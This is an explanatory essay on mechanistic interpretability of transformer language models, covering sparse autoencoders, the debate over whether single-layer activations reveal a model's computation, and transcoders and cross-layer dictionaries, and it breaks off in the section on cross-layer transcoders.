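# Interpreting neural networks through their weights and cross-layer structure

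## Activations, weights and what counts as a faithful account

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by describing the computations inside it. Anyone who has a model's files can look up every number in them and repeat every multiplication. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, knowing all of the arithmetic is not the same as understanding the algorithm. The numbers come from training rather than from a programmer, and they have no labels.

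Researchers therefore look for larger units that a person can understand. Most have searched the values a model computes at one layer for recurring patterns, chiefly with sparse autoencoders. Newer methods use more of the model. Some imitate how a layer turns its input into its output, some cover many layers at once, and some decompose the model's weights. Whether these methods find computation that sparse autoencoders miss, and whether they describe the model more faithfully, depends a good deal on what counts as a faithful description.

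### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treated it as a shared channel, from which each component of the model reads and to which it writes by addition. If we leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector, layer $\ell$ does the following to the stream $h$:

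$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of all earlier components. A component in layer 2 can therefore pass a result directly to one in layer 20.

The attention part of a layer moves information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to give every token a query, a key and a value. How well one token's query matches another's key determines how much of the second token's value flows to the first. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, writes the result into the stream. Queries and keys control where information comes from, and the value and output matrices control what information moves.

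The feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the stream into a wider hidden layer, where each coordinate is a neuron. A nonlinear function $\sigma$, such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero), acts on each coordinate separately, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the stream. A row of $W_1$ determines what a neuron responds to, and the matching column of $W_2$ determines what it adds to the stream.

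The matrices and the offsets $b$ are the model's weights, or parameters. Training fixes them, and they are the same for every input. The activations are the values the model computes with those weights on a particular text: the stream, the queries and keys, and the values of the neurons. The weights are roughly like a computer program, and the activations are like the contents of the machine's memory while the program runs.

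### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a network hard to interpret neuron by neuron. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small ReLU networks on synthetic data and found that superposition happens when features are sparse, meaning that each is present on only a few inputs. This overlap causes interference between features, which the nonlinearity has to filter out. For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that neurons can come to mix concepts even where there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

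A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to undo the overlap. It takes the activation $h$ at one place in the model, encodes it as a much longer list $z$, and decodes that list into an approximation of $h$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{in}}h + b_{\mathrm{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{out}}z + b_{\mathrm{out}}$$

Each entry of $z$, together with its column of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$, is a learned feature: the column gives a direction in activation space, and the entry gives how strongly that direction is present. Training minimises

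$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1\,\big]$$

The squared error rewards accuracy. The penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values in $z$, pushes most entries to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the squared error. Researchers would prefer to penalize the number of non-zero entries directly, but that count has no useful gradient for training, so they use the sum of absolute values instead. The average count over inputs, called L0, is the usual measure of sparsity; an L0 of 50 means that about 50 features are active at a time. Penalizing absolute values also shrinks the activations of features that should be active, and several later variants of the SAE exist mainly to avoid this.

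Suppose now that a layer's output carries just two features. One is present when the text is inside a quotation. The other is present when the text is both in French and about law. An SAE trained on many such outputs can recover the two directions and give the right strengths on every input. But consider how the layer might have arrived at the second feature. Let $x$ be 1 for French text and $y$ be 1 for legal text, and 0 otherwise. One neuron is enough:

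$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$$

Two neurons, combined differently, also do it:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$$

Both expressions equal 1 when $x$ and $y$ are both 1, and 0 in the other three cases. The outputs are identical on all the data, so the SAE is identical too. But the layers compute different functions. When $x$ and $y$ are both 0.5, the single neuron gives 0 and the pair gives 0.5. The SAE correctly describes what the output represents in either case, but it doesn't show which computation produced it.

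The model may also only partly determine the SAE's description of it. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features.

### Two ways to go beyond one layer

Methods that use more of the network than an SAE does can differ from it in which parts of the network they use for fitting and in what they decompose.

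| Method | Places the fit uses | What it decomposes |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | One layer | Activations |
| Crosscoder | Several layers | Activations |
| Transcoder | The input and output of one MLP | An input-output map |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The inputs and outputs of MLPs at many layers | Input-output maps |
| Parameter decomposition | The weight matrices and the model's output | Weights |

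A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared set of features. A transcoder is a wide, sparse replacement for an MLP that predicts the MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs. Parameter decomposition writes the weights as a sum of simple pieces, few of which matter on any one input. These methods are all non-local, meaning they are fitted to more than one place in the network or to its weights. The crosscoder is closer to an SAE than the others are, because it describes only what the layers contain, even when it spans the entire depth of a model.

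In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) object that SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders all decompose the activations entering and leaving a mechanism, but not the mechanism itself. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. A transcoder has a different mathematical form from the layer it imitates, so its features are hard to trace back to that layer's weights and nonlinearities. Sharkey and Bushnaq co-wrote both papers and develop parameter decomposition, so these objections are partly a case for their own research programme.

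That case is reasonable, but working on the weights also leaves open which decomposition to use. A matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, and *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced an early form of parameter decomposition, starts from the point that some of these sums explain a network better than others. Choosing among them requires a further criterion, and every method in the table uses some version of faithfulness.

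### Four meanings of "faithful"

The word covers at least four different achievements, and a method can have some without the others.

An account may rebuild the activations. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|_2^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a value of 1 means that the account does no better than guessing the average every time.

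An account may instead match the model's outputs when researchers put it in the place of the part it describes and run the model. A language model's output is a probability for each possible next token, and the standard way to compare the original probabilities $p$ with the new ones $q$ is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

It is zero when the two agree exactly and grows when $q$ gives little probability to tokens that $p$ makes likely. A cruder measure is the share of cases in which both put the same token first. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) used both measures and found that one small model kept the same top token 98.7% of the time when transcoders replaced its MLPs. Results can be much worse. Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million features that, when inserted into GPT-4, raised the model's prediction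 error to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A more demanding requirement is that the account predict what happens when somebody intervenes on the model. The most common intervention is ablation, which means removing or shrinking a part, or setting it to its average, and seeing what changes. Some researchers instead use resampling, which replaces the part's value with its value on another input. The choice of method can matter a great deal. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits, which are parts of the network thought to carry out a task. On a task about which of two numbers is greater, the circuit that reproduced less of the model's behaviour got the better standard score in 4.4% of pairs under resampling, and in 53.4% when the experimenters set the removed parts to zero.

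Manipulating a feature and measuring the effect in the original model provides a check that is partly independent of the stand-in being tested, which output matching does not. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) acknowledges this, though it criticizes accepting a stand-in because its outputs look right. Correctly predicting an intervention's effect still does not prove that an account is faithful. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an edit changed the model's answer through a route that was inactive until the edit activated it. Conversely, a part that the model does use may look unused under ablation because another part does the same job.

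Finally, an account is mechanistically faithful if it uses the same steps as the model. Most people in the field want this kind of faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it explanatory faithfulness and contrast it with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the outputs match.

For example, two programs can both sort a list by insertion, keeping the front of the list in order and repeatedly putting the next number into its place there, but find that place differently. The first moves left from the end of the ordered part until it meets a smaller number. The second compares the new number with one near the middle, discards the half where it cannot belong, and repeats. If the ordered part is 2, 5, 7, 9 and the next number is 6, the first program compares 6 with 9, 7 and 5, while the second compares it with 7 and then 5. Both produce 2, 5, 6, 7, 9.

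Both programs produce the same list after each insertion, whatever the input. If we use the halving program to explain the walking one, it therefore reproduces every recorded list and the correct output, but it is wrong about how the walking program finds each number's place. An intervention reveals the difference. If an observer changes the 9 to a 1 just before the 6 is inserted, the walking program stops at once and produces 2, 5, 7, 1, 6, while the halving program produces 2, 5, 6, 7, 1.

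Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues more hopefully that two sorting algorithms would probably have to be the same if their memory had to match after every step. A transcoder is similarly constrained, because it must predict each MLP's true output using only one nonlinearity of its own. This is less reassuring when the steps are large. One MLP can do a great deal between its input and its output, just as one insertion involves several comparisons, and Olah constructs a small case in which a transcoder diverges from the layer it imitates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal definition has the same problem. It requires an explanation's intermediate values to match the model's at each layer, and the halving program meets that requirement if an insertion counts as a layer.

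Outside toy examples, nobody knows the true steps a model takes, so research groups measure different substitutes and use "faithfulness" to mean different things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) measure mechanistic faithfulness by how similarly a stand-in and the original model respond to the same disturbance. Bushnaq and colleagues call a decomposition mechanistically faithful if the pieces that matter on an input still suffice when any combination of the others is removed. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, "faithfulness" means only that the pieces add up to the original weights. A list of the individual weights, one per piece, would meet this condition perfectly but explain nothing.

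## The argument that one layer's activations cannot reveal the computation

An SAE could fully meet its training objective and still describe the wrong thing. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, set out this worry through small worked examples in their post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They distinguish "features of the activations" from "features of the model".

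Features of the activations are the features that best explain the statistics of the vectors at one layer. One could define them precisely as the features that describe those vectors in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the variables that the model's computations use. To find them, one would look for the features that give the simplest graph of the whole model, where each node is a feature and each edge links an earlier feature to a later one it helps compute.

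The first definition refers only to the activations, while the second also depends on what the rest of the network does with them. An SAE can't show which computation produced a layer's output or how later weights use that output. The same is true of other methods that use only one layer's activations, such as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance. It is not yet known how often the two kinds of feature differ in practice.

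### Structure that comes from the data

Suppose a model receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and computes some function of them. In the data, every pair lies on a complicated curve, but the model's computation doesn't use the curve. A plot of the activations will still show it, and an SAE will use its features to describe it, although the model would do the same arithmetic if the points filled the whole plane. Real text contains far more regularities than a model can learn to use. Since activations are functions of the text, many of the unused regularities will still appear in them. Chughtai and Bushnaq conclude that a full account of the activations could be harder to produce than a full account of the model.

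Untrained networks provide a partial check on this argument. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted SAEs to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies of them with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and the explanation scored well if a language model could use it to tell where the feature was active. In many settings, explanations for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. When they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, the scores fell to near chance.

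High scores of this kind can therefore come from the text and the architecture. But in later layers, the features of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those of random networks mostly still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues also point out that a random network does compute something, since it passes on the sparse structure of its input, and an SAE may describe that computation correctly. Their result is better evidence against a popular measure of SAE quality than against the features of trained models.

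Several readers of the Apollo post suggested a simpler way to handle the curve example, which is to intervene on the features. If removing a feature leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, the feature probably reflects the data rather than the model's computation. If adding the feature's direction to the activations (steering) changes the behaviour as expected, the model probably uses it. These tests are a useful filter and could help compare methods for finding features. However, they don't find the right features themselves, and a direction that is merely close to one the model uses will also pass.

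### Why sparsity does not settle the choice

Suppose a layer's activations lie on a one-dimensional curve that winds through a ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 features can follow the curve closely by giving each short segment its own feature, so that only a few are active at a time. But later layers might use 100 directions that follow most of the curve more coarsely and a few crucial stretches more finely. Both dictionaries describe the activations sparsely. The activations alone don't show which stretches are crucial, because that depends on how later layers use each stretch. According to Chughtai and Bushnaq, an SAE at the very start of the small language model GPT-2 learns a set of features like the 500, which divide up the model's encoding of each token's position in the text.

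The SAE's design also affects the result. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* argues that each design assumes a particular geometry in the data, so changing the design can reveal some concepts or hide others.

In the post's best-known example, a layer represents four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features could learn blue, red, square and circle. Two of these are active for every object, so L0 is 2. But it could instead learn one feature for each combination, which gives an L0 of 1. Training rewards sparsity, so the SAE will learn the combinations.

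SAEs may not merge features in this way when several colours and shapes are present at once. Suppose $k$ colours and $k$ shapes are present, and a composed feature is active whenever both of its parts are. Then the composed dictionary has $k^2$ active features and the factored one has $2k$. The composed dictionary is sparser when $k=1$, they are equally sparse when $k=2$, and the factored one is sparser from $k=3$ onwards. For example, with nine possible values per factor and three active, there are 81 composed features with an L0 of 9, or 18 factored features with an L0 of 6. A well-tuned SAE should then learn the factored set. The factored set also needs far fewer dictionary entries, which matters when the dictionary is small.

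Chughtai and Bushnaq accept this calculation, but it doesn't help the SAE much. Later layers might still read the 81 combinations, perhaps because the model has stored a separate fact about each. Which set is sparser depends on $k$, a property of the data, not on the weights that read the layer.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the best case for working from activations alone. It assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ features from some well-behaved dictionary, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs, with enough variation in their strengths. It then proves that no other well-behaved dictionary of the same size and sparsity fits the activations, that no sparser one does, and that any smaller one that fits must use at least $2K$ features on some input.

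They also tested the theory's prediction that small SAEs should recover the most common features and larger ones should keep them. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into vectors. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in every larger SAE. Pairs of SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. The matches across SAE sizes are good evidence against the view that SAE features are mostly artifacts of dictionary size.

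The theorem is weaker evidence about computation. It doesn't cover the colour and shape example, because some combinations of features, such as red with blue, never occur there. Where it does apply, it identifies the sparsest description of the activations. That later layers use this description is a further assumption, which researchers cannot test with vectors from the end of a model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such a theorem applies to a real model only if its assumptions hold there, or if someone proves that it still holds without them. Barez and colleagues describe how to make the assumptions hold by fine-tuning a model until its activations are sparse combinations of a fixed SAE's features. Researchers can then recover the features, but fine-tuning has changed the model they set out to explain.

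A common argument against treating SAE features as the model's own is that SAEs trained from different random starting points learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features recurred across such SAEs when they were trained on one MLP of the language model Llama 3 8B. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful breakdown of the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

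Some of this instability can be fixed. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that in certain models a few enormous activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, which each SAE breaks up differently. When they removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in a second run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. But agreement between runs wouldn't answer the Apollo argument either, because in the first colour and shape example every run could learn the same four composed features.

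### Whether a composed description is good enough

Some readers doubted that composed features do much harm. They argued that anyone with features for "red square" and "red circle" can add up their effects on later layers to get the effect of red. Both features also mean something to a person, which might matter more than whether the model itself uses them as units. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that the same defence would work for individual neurons, since neurons describe a layer's activations without error and every feature of the model is some combination of them. The hard part is knowing which combinations matter, and that requires information about later layers.

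The reply is right about computation but undervalues composed features. A feature such as "red square" is readable, unlike a typical neuron, and composed features may be adequate for listing the concepts present in a layer. They are worse for tracing a computation. A rule that depends only on redness needs one edge if the dictionary has a feature for red. If the dictionary instead has a composed feature for red with each of 50 shapes, the rule needs 50 edges, and nothing in the dictionary shows that those edges belong together.

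Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, extends the problem to a case where no single dictionary works. A model has features for 1,000 animals, and it places them in a space with 50 dimensions for attributes such as size and furriness. Some of its circuits read the animal directions $f_i$, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions $g_j$, for example to work out that a furry animal may trouble people with allergies. The activation $a$ can be written in terms of either:

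$$a=\sum_{i=1}^{1000}c_i f_i=\sum_{j=1}^{50}d_j g_j$$

A circuit that reads size connects to all 1,000 animals in the animal dictionary, and a circuit that reads "elephant" connects to all 50 attributes in the attribute dictionary. Combining the two dictionaries doesn't work either, because each set sums to $a$ and together they give $2a$. Halving every coefficient corrects the total, but then the coefficients no longer equal the values that the circuits read, and each circuit connects to both sets.

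One objection is that the attributes must then be the real units, because this model cannot represent an elephant apart from its attributes. Bushnaq accepts this but answers that certain bundles of attributes are still special because circuits read them, and a graph drawn only in attributes would not show this. That answer seems correct for the model as described. Bushnaq expects real language models to contain many such cases, but this is a guess that no measurement supports.

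### Directions that a computation leaves unused

The last example in the post is about an MLP's hidden layer. Suppose that ten neurons together approximate $x^2$. A version with three neurons is easier to check:

$$x^2\approx \mathrm{ReLU}(x)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$$

This is exact at 0, 1, 2 and 3. When $x=3$, the neurons have the values $(3,2,1)$, and the output weights $(1,2,2)$ turn them into 9. The values $(5,2,0)$ would also give 9, because only the position along the direction $(1,2,2)$ affects the output. With ten neurons, still only one of ten perpendicular directions would affect it. An SAE or PCA applied to the neurons' values doesn't use the output weights, so it won't necessarily find that direction.

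One reader noticed that the gradient of the output with respect to the neurons does identify the direction, because that gradient is $(1,2,2)$. But the gradient contains information about the weights after the layer, so this supports Apollo's point. Anyone could also read the direction from the output weights.

A computation is harder to find when it shares neurons with many others. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine an MLP with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons, and writes the results to a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. The average neuron then takes part in 20 functions. The output matrix maps 40,000 dimensions to 10,000, so at least 30,000 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on the output. An SAE on the hidden layer still has to reconstruct the activations in those dimensions. Its features might look sensible, since each would be active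 on inputs that involve a particular function, but their connections to the next layer would be tangled.

Whether a network can do this depends on how much the functions interfere. *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives a construction for fitting $T$ small networks of width $d$ into one of width $D$ when only $z$ of them are active at a time. For the average error to stay below the signal,

$$\sqrt{\frac{zTd^2}{D^2}}$$

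must be small. The number of circuits can therefore grow only with the square of the width, whereas the number of features that a layer can merely store grows exponentially. *Rotations in Superposition* tested the construction with hand-set weights and found that it worked when $T(d/D)^2$ was below about 0.004. For the 80,000 functions this quantity is 0.005, near the edge of that range, although the largest errors in the construction appear only from the second layer onwards. So the imagined layer isn't absurd. Whether trained language models contain anything like it is a separate matter.

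Unused directions also cause trouble for the idea of testing features by intervention. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined a method that copies part of the activation $u_B$ from one input into the activation $u_A$ from another, along a chosen direction $v$ of length 1:

$$u_A'=u_A+\big((u_B-u_A)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

Let $v$ be the sum of an unused part, which the next weight matrix maps to zero, and a used part, which affects the output. Suppose the two inputs differ along the unused part but not along the used part. Then neither part explains why the model normally treats the inputs differently. But the intervention measures the difference along the unused part and then moves the activation along all of $v$, including the used part. This changes the model's behaviour, so $v$ looks like a variable the model uses.

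In the cases Makelov and colleagues examined, the effect disappeared when they intervened only along the part the matrix reads. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes their case for calling this an illusion. Either way, a successful intervention is stronger evidence when someone has also checked what the next weights read.

### What the argument leaves to experiment

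Weights alone also leave out information needed to interpret a network. One reader of the Apollo post gave the example of a classifier that separates A from B. Nobody can tell from its weights whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are, because the same weights could be safe for one problem and dangerous for another. This is a good reason not to study weights in isolation, but it doesn't justify studying one layer in isolation. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) addresses this problem by learning activation features and weight components together, and describes each component by the features it reads or writes.

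Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that their argument was not conclusive, which is why their title includes "may". They also conceded that some of their examples are problems for ordinary transcoders and crosscoders too. Suppose an MLP rotates the plane that contains the unused curve. A crosscoder fitted before and after the rotation can still give each segment of the curve its own feature, and a transcoder can predict each rotated segment from the original one. Nothing in either method particularly favours separating colour from shape. A transcoder does better with $x^2$, because it has to predict only the MLP's output and can ignore the unused directions, but it may need several features to approximate the function. Apollo proposed decomposing the weights directly, but Chughtai and Bushnaq doubted that the standard version of any method public at the time could handle every example.

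The logical part of the argument establishes only that one layer's activations do not determine how the rest of the network uses them. The claim that SAEs mislead people about real models also depends on facts about trained networks. It requires that a substantial part of what SAEs describe has no effect on later computation, or that later layers read features that differ from the sparsest ones. The examples with shared neurons and with animals also require that language models pack many circuits into the same neurons, or read the same activations in several incompatible ways. Any of these conditions could turn out to be rare.

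There would be stronger evidence for these claims if, in a small network with a known algorithm, a non-local method found the algorithm's variables and an equally sparse SAE didn't. In a language model, where nobody knows the algorithm, the method's units should predict the effects of interventions better than SAE features do, including interventions that separate things that normally occur together. Better reconstruction wouldn't establish the claims, because the composed dictionary for colour and shape already reconstructs its layer perfectly.

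## Transcoders and dictionaries that span layers

To explain a computation, a method has to connect features in one layer to the features they produce in a later one. Training one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output gives a dictionary of features for each. But even with the MLP's weights available, its nonlinearity makes it hard to tell which input features produce which output features.

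### How a transcoder bridges the nonlinearity

Let $z$ be the activation of a feature before the MLP, $y$ the MLP's output, and $z'$ the activation of a feature after it. A standard estimate of how much the first feature contributes to the second multiplies the activation by a gradient:

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z}=z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

The last factor depends on which neurons are active. The neuron in the earlier example was $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$, where $x$ stands for French and $y$ for legal text. When both equal 1, the gradient with respect to $x$ is 1. When $x$ is 0.5 and $y$ is 0, the gradient is 0, although the weights are the same. An SAE feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own threshold.

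An experiment on one text is weak evidence about how a model processes other texts. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an experiment in which a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many texts doesn't solve the problem, because the average no longer explains what happens on any particular text.

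Their solution is to replace the MLP with a transcoder:

$$z(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \mathrm{TC}(x)=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z(x)+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal L=\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2+\lambda\|z(x)\|_1$$

This is the architecture of an SAE, except that the target is the MLP's output. Each feature has an encoder vector $e$ (a row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$), which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector $d$ (a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$), which determines what it adds to the stream. Leaving attention and normalisation aside, the direct path from one transcoder to a later one consists only of addition. Feature $i$ therefore contributes

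$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

to the input of a later feature $j$. Only $z_i$ changes with the text. The dot product is fixed once training ends, so it describes the connection for every input. The nonlinearity hasn't gone away, but each feature now has just one, applied to the sum of its inputs.

Dunefsky and colleagues applied the same calculation to the vocabulary, multiplying one feature's encoder vector by the model's vector for every token. The highest-scoring tokens were fragments such as "kowski", "owsky" and "zyk", so they could identify it as a surname feature without any example texts. Transcoder features also seemed no harder to understand than SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind from one layer of the language model Pythia-410M, they found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, a difference too small to favour either method.

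A single transcoder feature is still a simple function. Ameisen and colleagues show this with addition. Suppose a feature's input before the threshold is a sum of one term for each of two numbers, $p(a,b)=u(a)+v(b)$. Then

$$p(1,4)+p(2,3)=p(1,3)+p(2,4)$$

A feature meant to detect "the sum is 5" must be active for $1+4$ and $2+3$. If each addend contributes separately to the feature's pre-activation, the pre-activations for these two inputs have the same total as those for $1+3$ and $2+4$. At least one of the latter two must then exceed the threshold, so the feature is also active for a sum of 4 or 6. An MLP can avoid this by combining several neurons. If $s$ is the sum, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-4)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-5)+\mathrm{ReLU}(s-6)$ equals 1 at 5 and 0 at every other whole number. A transcoder can copy this output with three features, but none of them means "the sum is 5".

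Some of what an MLP does is close to linear, and ordinary transcoders use up features representing it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) therefore added a direct linear term, $W_{\mathrm{skip}}x$, to the output of transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. These "skip transcoders" had lower error at the same sparsity. But part of the computation is now done by a dense matrix that isn't divided into interpretable units.

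### Features spread over several layers

A per-layer transcoder treats each MLP as a separate step, but a model need not work that way. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, point out that two neighbouring MLPs are almost parallel. Both add to the same residual stream and read nearly the same contents from it, though the second also reads the first's output. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it can spread one step over the neurons of several layers, which is called cross-layer superposition. For example, layer 5 might supply 60% of a feature's strength and layer 6 the rest, in which case separate dictionaries for the two layers would each contain a partial feature.

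Features can also persist across layers. Lindsey and colleagues imagine two features that are present in five successive layers. The model combines them into a third, which appears in the last three of those layers. Per-layer SAEs need $5+5+3=13$ features to describe this, whereas an ideal shared dictionary needs three. The per-layer description also has many edges that only represent a feature causing itself.

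The crosscoder is such a dictionary. If $a^\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $f$ contains the shared feature activations, it computes

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}a^\ell+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat a^\ell=W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec}}f+b^\ell_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal L=\sum_\ell\|a^\ell-\hat a^\ell\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\sum_\ell\|W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec},i}\|_2$$

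The penalty multiplies each activation by the total length of the feature's decoder vectors. Without that factor, training could make the penalty tiny by shrinking the activations $f$ and lengthening the decoders.

A crosscoder treats a feature as the same across layers if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction changes. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that feature directions changed substantially from layer to layer, even where a feature stayed strong. Most features were strongest in one layer and faded on either side, often gradually. This pattern is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but also with one layer producing a feature and the next amplifying it.

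The basic crosscoder cannot represent the order of a computation, because it can use late layers to reconstruct early ones. A "weakly causal" version fixes this by restricting each feature to reading from one layer and writing to that layer and later ones. It needed three to four times as many features to perform as well as the basic version.

### Do crosscoder features really use many layers?

Long decoder vectors in many layers don't prove that a feature combines information from those layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested this by setting one layer's activations to zero at the crosscoder's input and measuring $S_i^\ell$, the average relative change in feature $i$. They defined the feature's functional coherence as

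$$c_i=\frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}$$

This ratio equals 1 if the feature depends on a single layer and the number of layers if the feature depends on all of them equally. With eight layers, changes of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and four zeros give a coherence of 2. The norm coherence is the same ratio computed from decoder lengths.

For a crosscoder on eight layers of Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 and functional coherence about 2. The typical feature wrote to nearly every layer, but one or two layers drove its activation.

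Low functional coherence shows where the crosscoder reads a feature, but the model may still hold that feature in all eight layers. Neighbouring points in the residual stream contain much of the same information, so a crosscoder can detect a persistent feature by reading just one of them. The poor quality of their features is stronger evidence against standard crosscoders. Demou and colleagues used features to classify texts by topic, language and similar properties, and scored the results by F1, which combines precision and recall. On three of four models, the standard crosscoder scored 13 to 18 points below SAEs trained on single layers.

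Their repair has two parts. A standard crosscoder learns a separate matrix for every layer, with nothing to link them. The factorised version instead builds each encoder weight from three small matrices, one for the activation coordinate $j$, one for the feature $i$ and one for the layer $\ell$:

$$E_{j,i,\ell}=\mathrm{Tr}\big(G^{(1)}_jG^{(2)}_iG^{(3)}_\ell\big)$$

The decoder has the same form, so all features draw on shared patterns across layers. Training also uses masking, which gives each layer's activations a 5% chance of being hidden from the encoder, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct every layer. A feature that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is hidden.

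Across the four models, the factorised crosscoders cut squared error by 25–50% compared with standard ones. With masking, they also had 3 to 13 times as many features that a language model judged to have a shared meaning. The results for Pythia-410M separate the effects of the two changes:

| Dictionary for Pythia-410M | Average F1 | Functional coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer SAE | 65.0 | Not applicable |
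| Standard crosscoder | 47.4 | About 2 |
| Factorised | 74.3 | About 2 |
| Factorised and masked | 68.1 | About 4 |

Factorisation alone gave the best classification and left coherence unchanged. Masking doubled coherence but made classification worse. Reading from too few layers therefore cannot be the main reason standard crosscoders classify badly. A more likely explanation is that nothing links their layers, although Demou and colleagues trained each variant only once per model and covered only eight middle layers.

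### Cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, combines the shared features of a crosscoder with the transcoder's task of predicting MLP outputs. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues used, each feature reads the residual stream $x^\ell$ at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and each later one:

$$a^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}x^\ell),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

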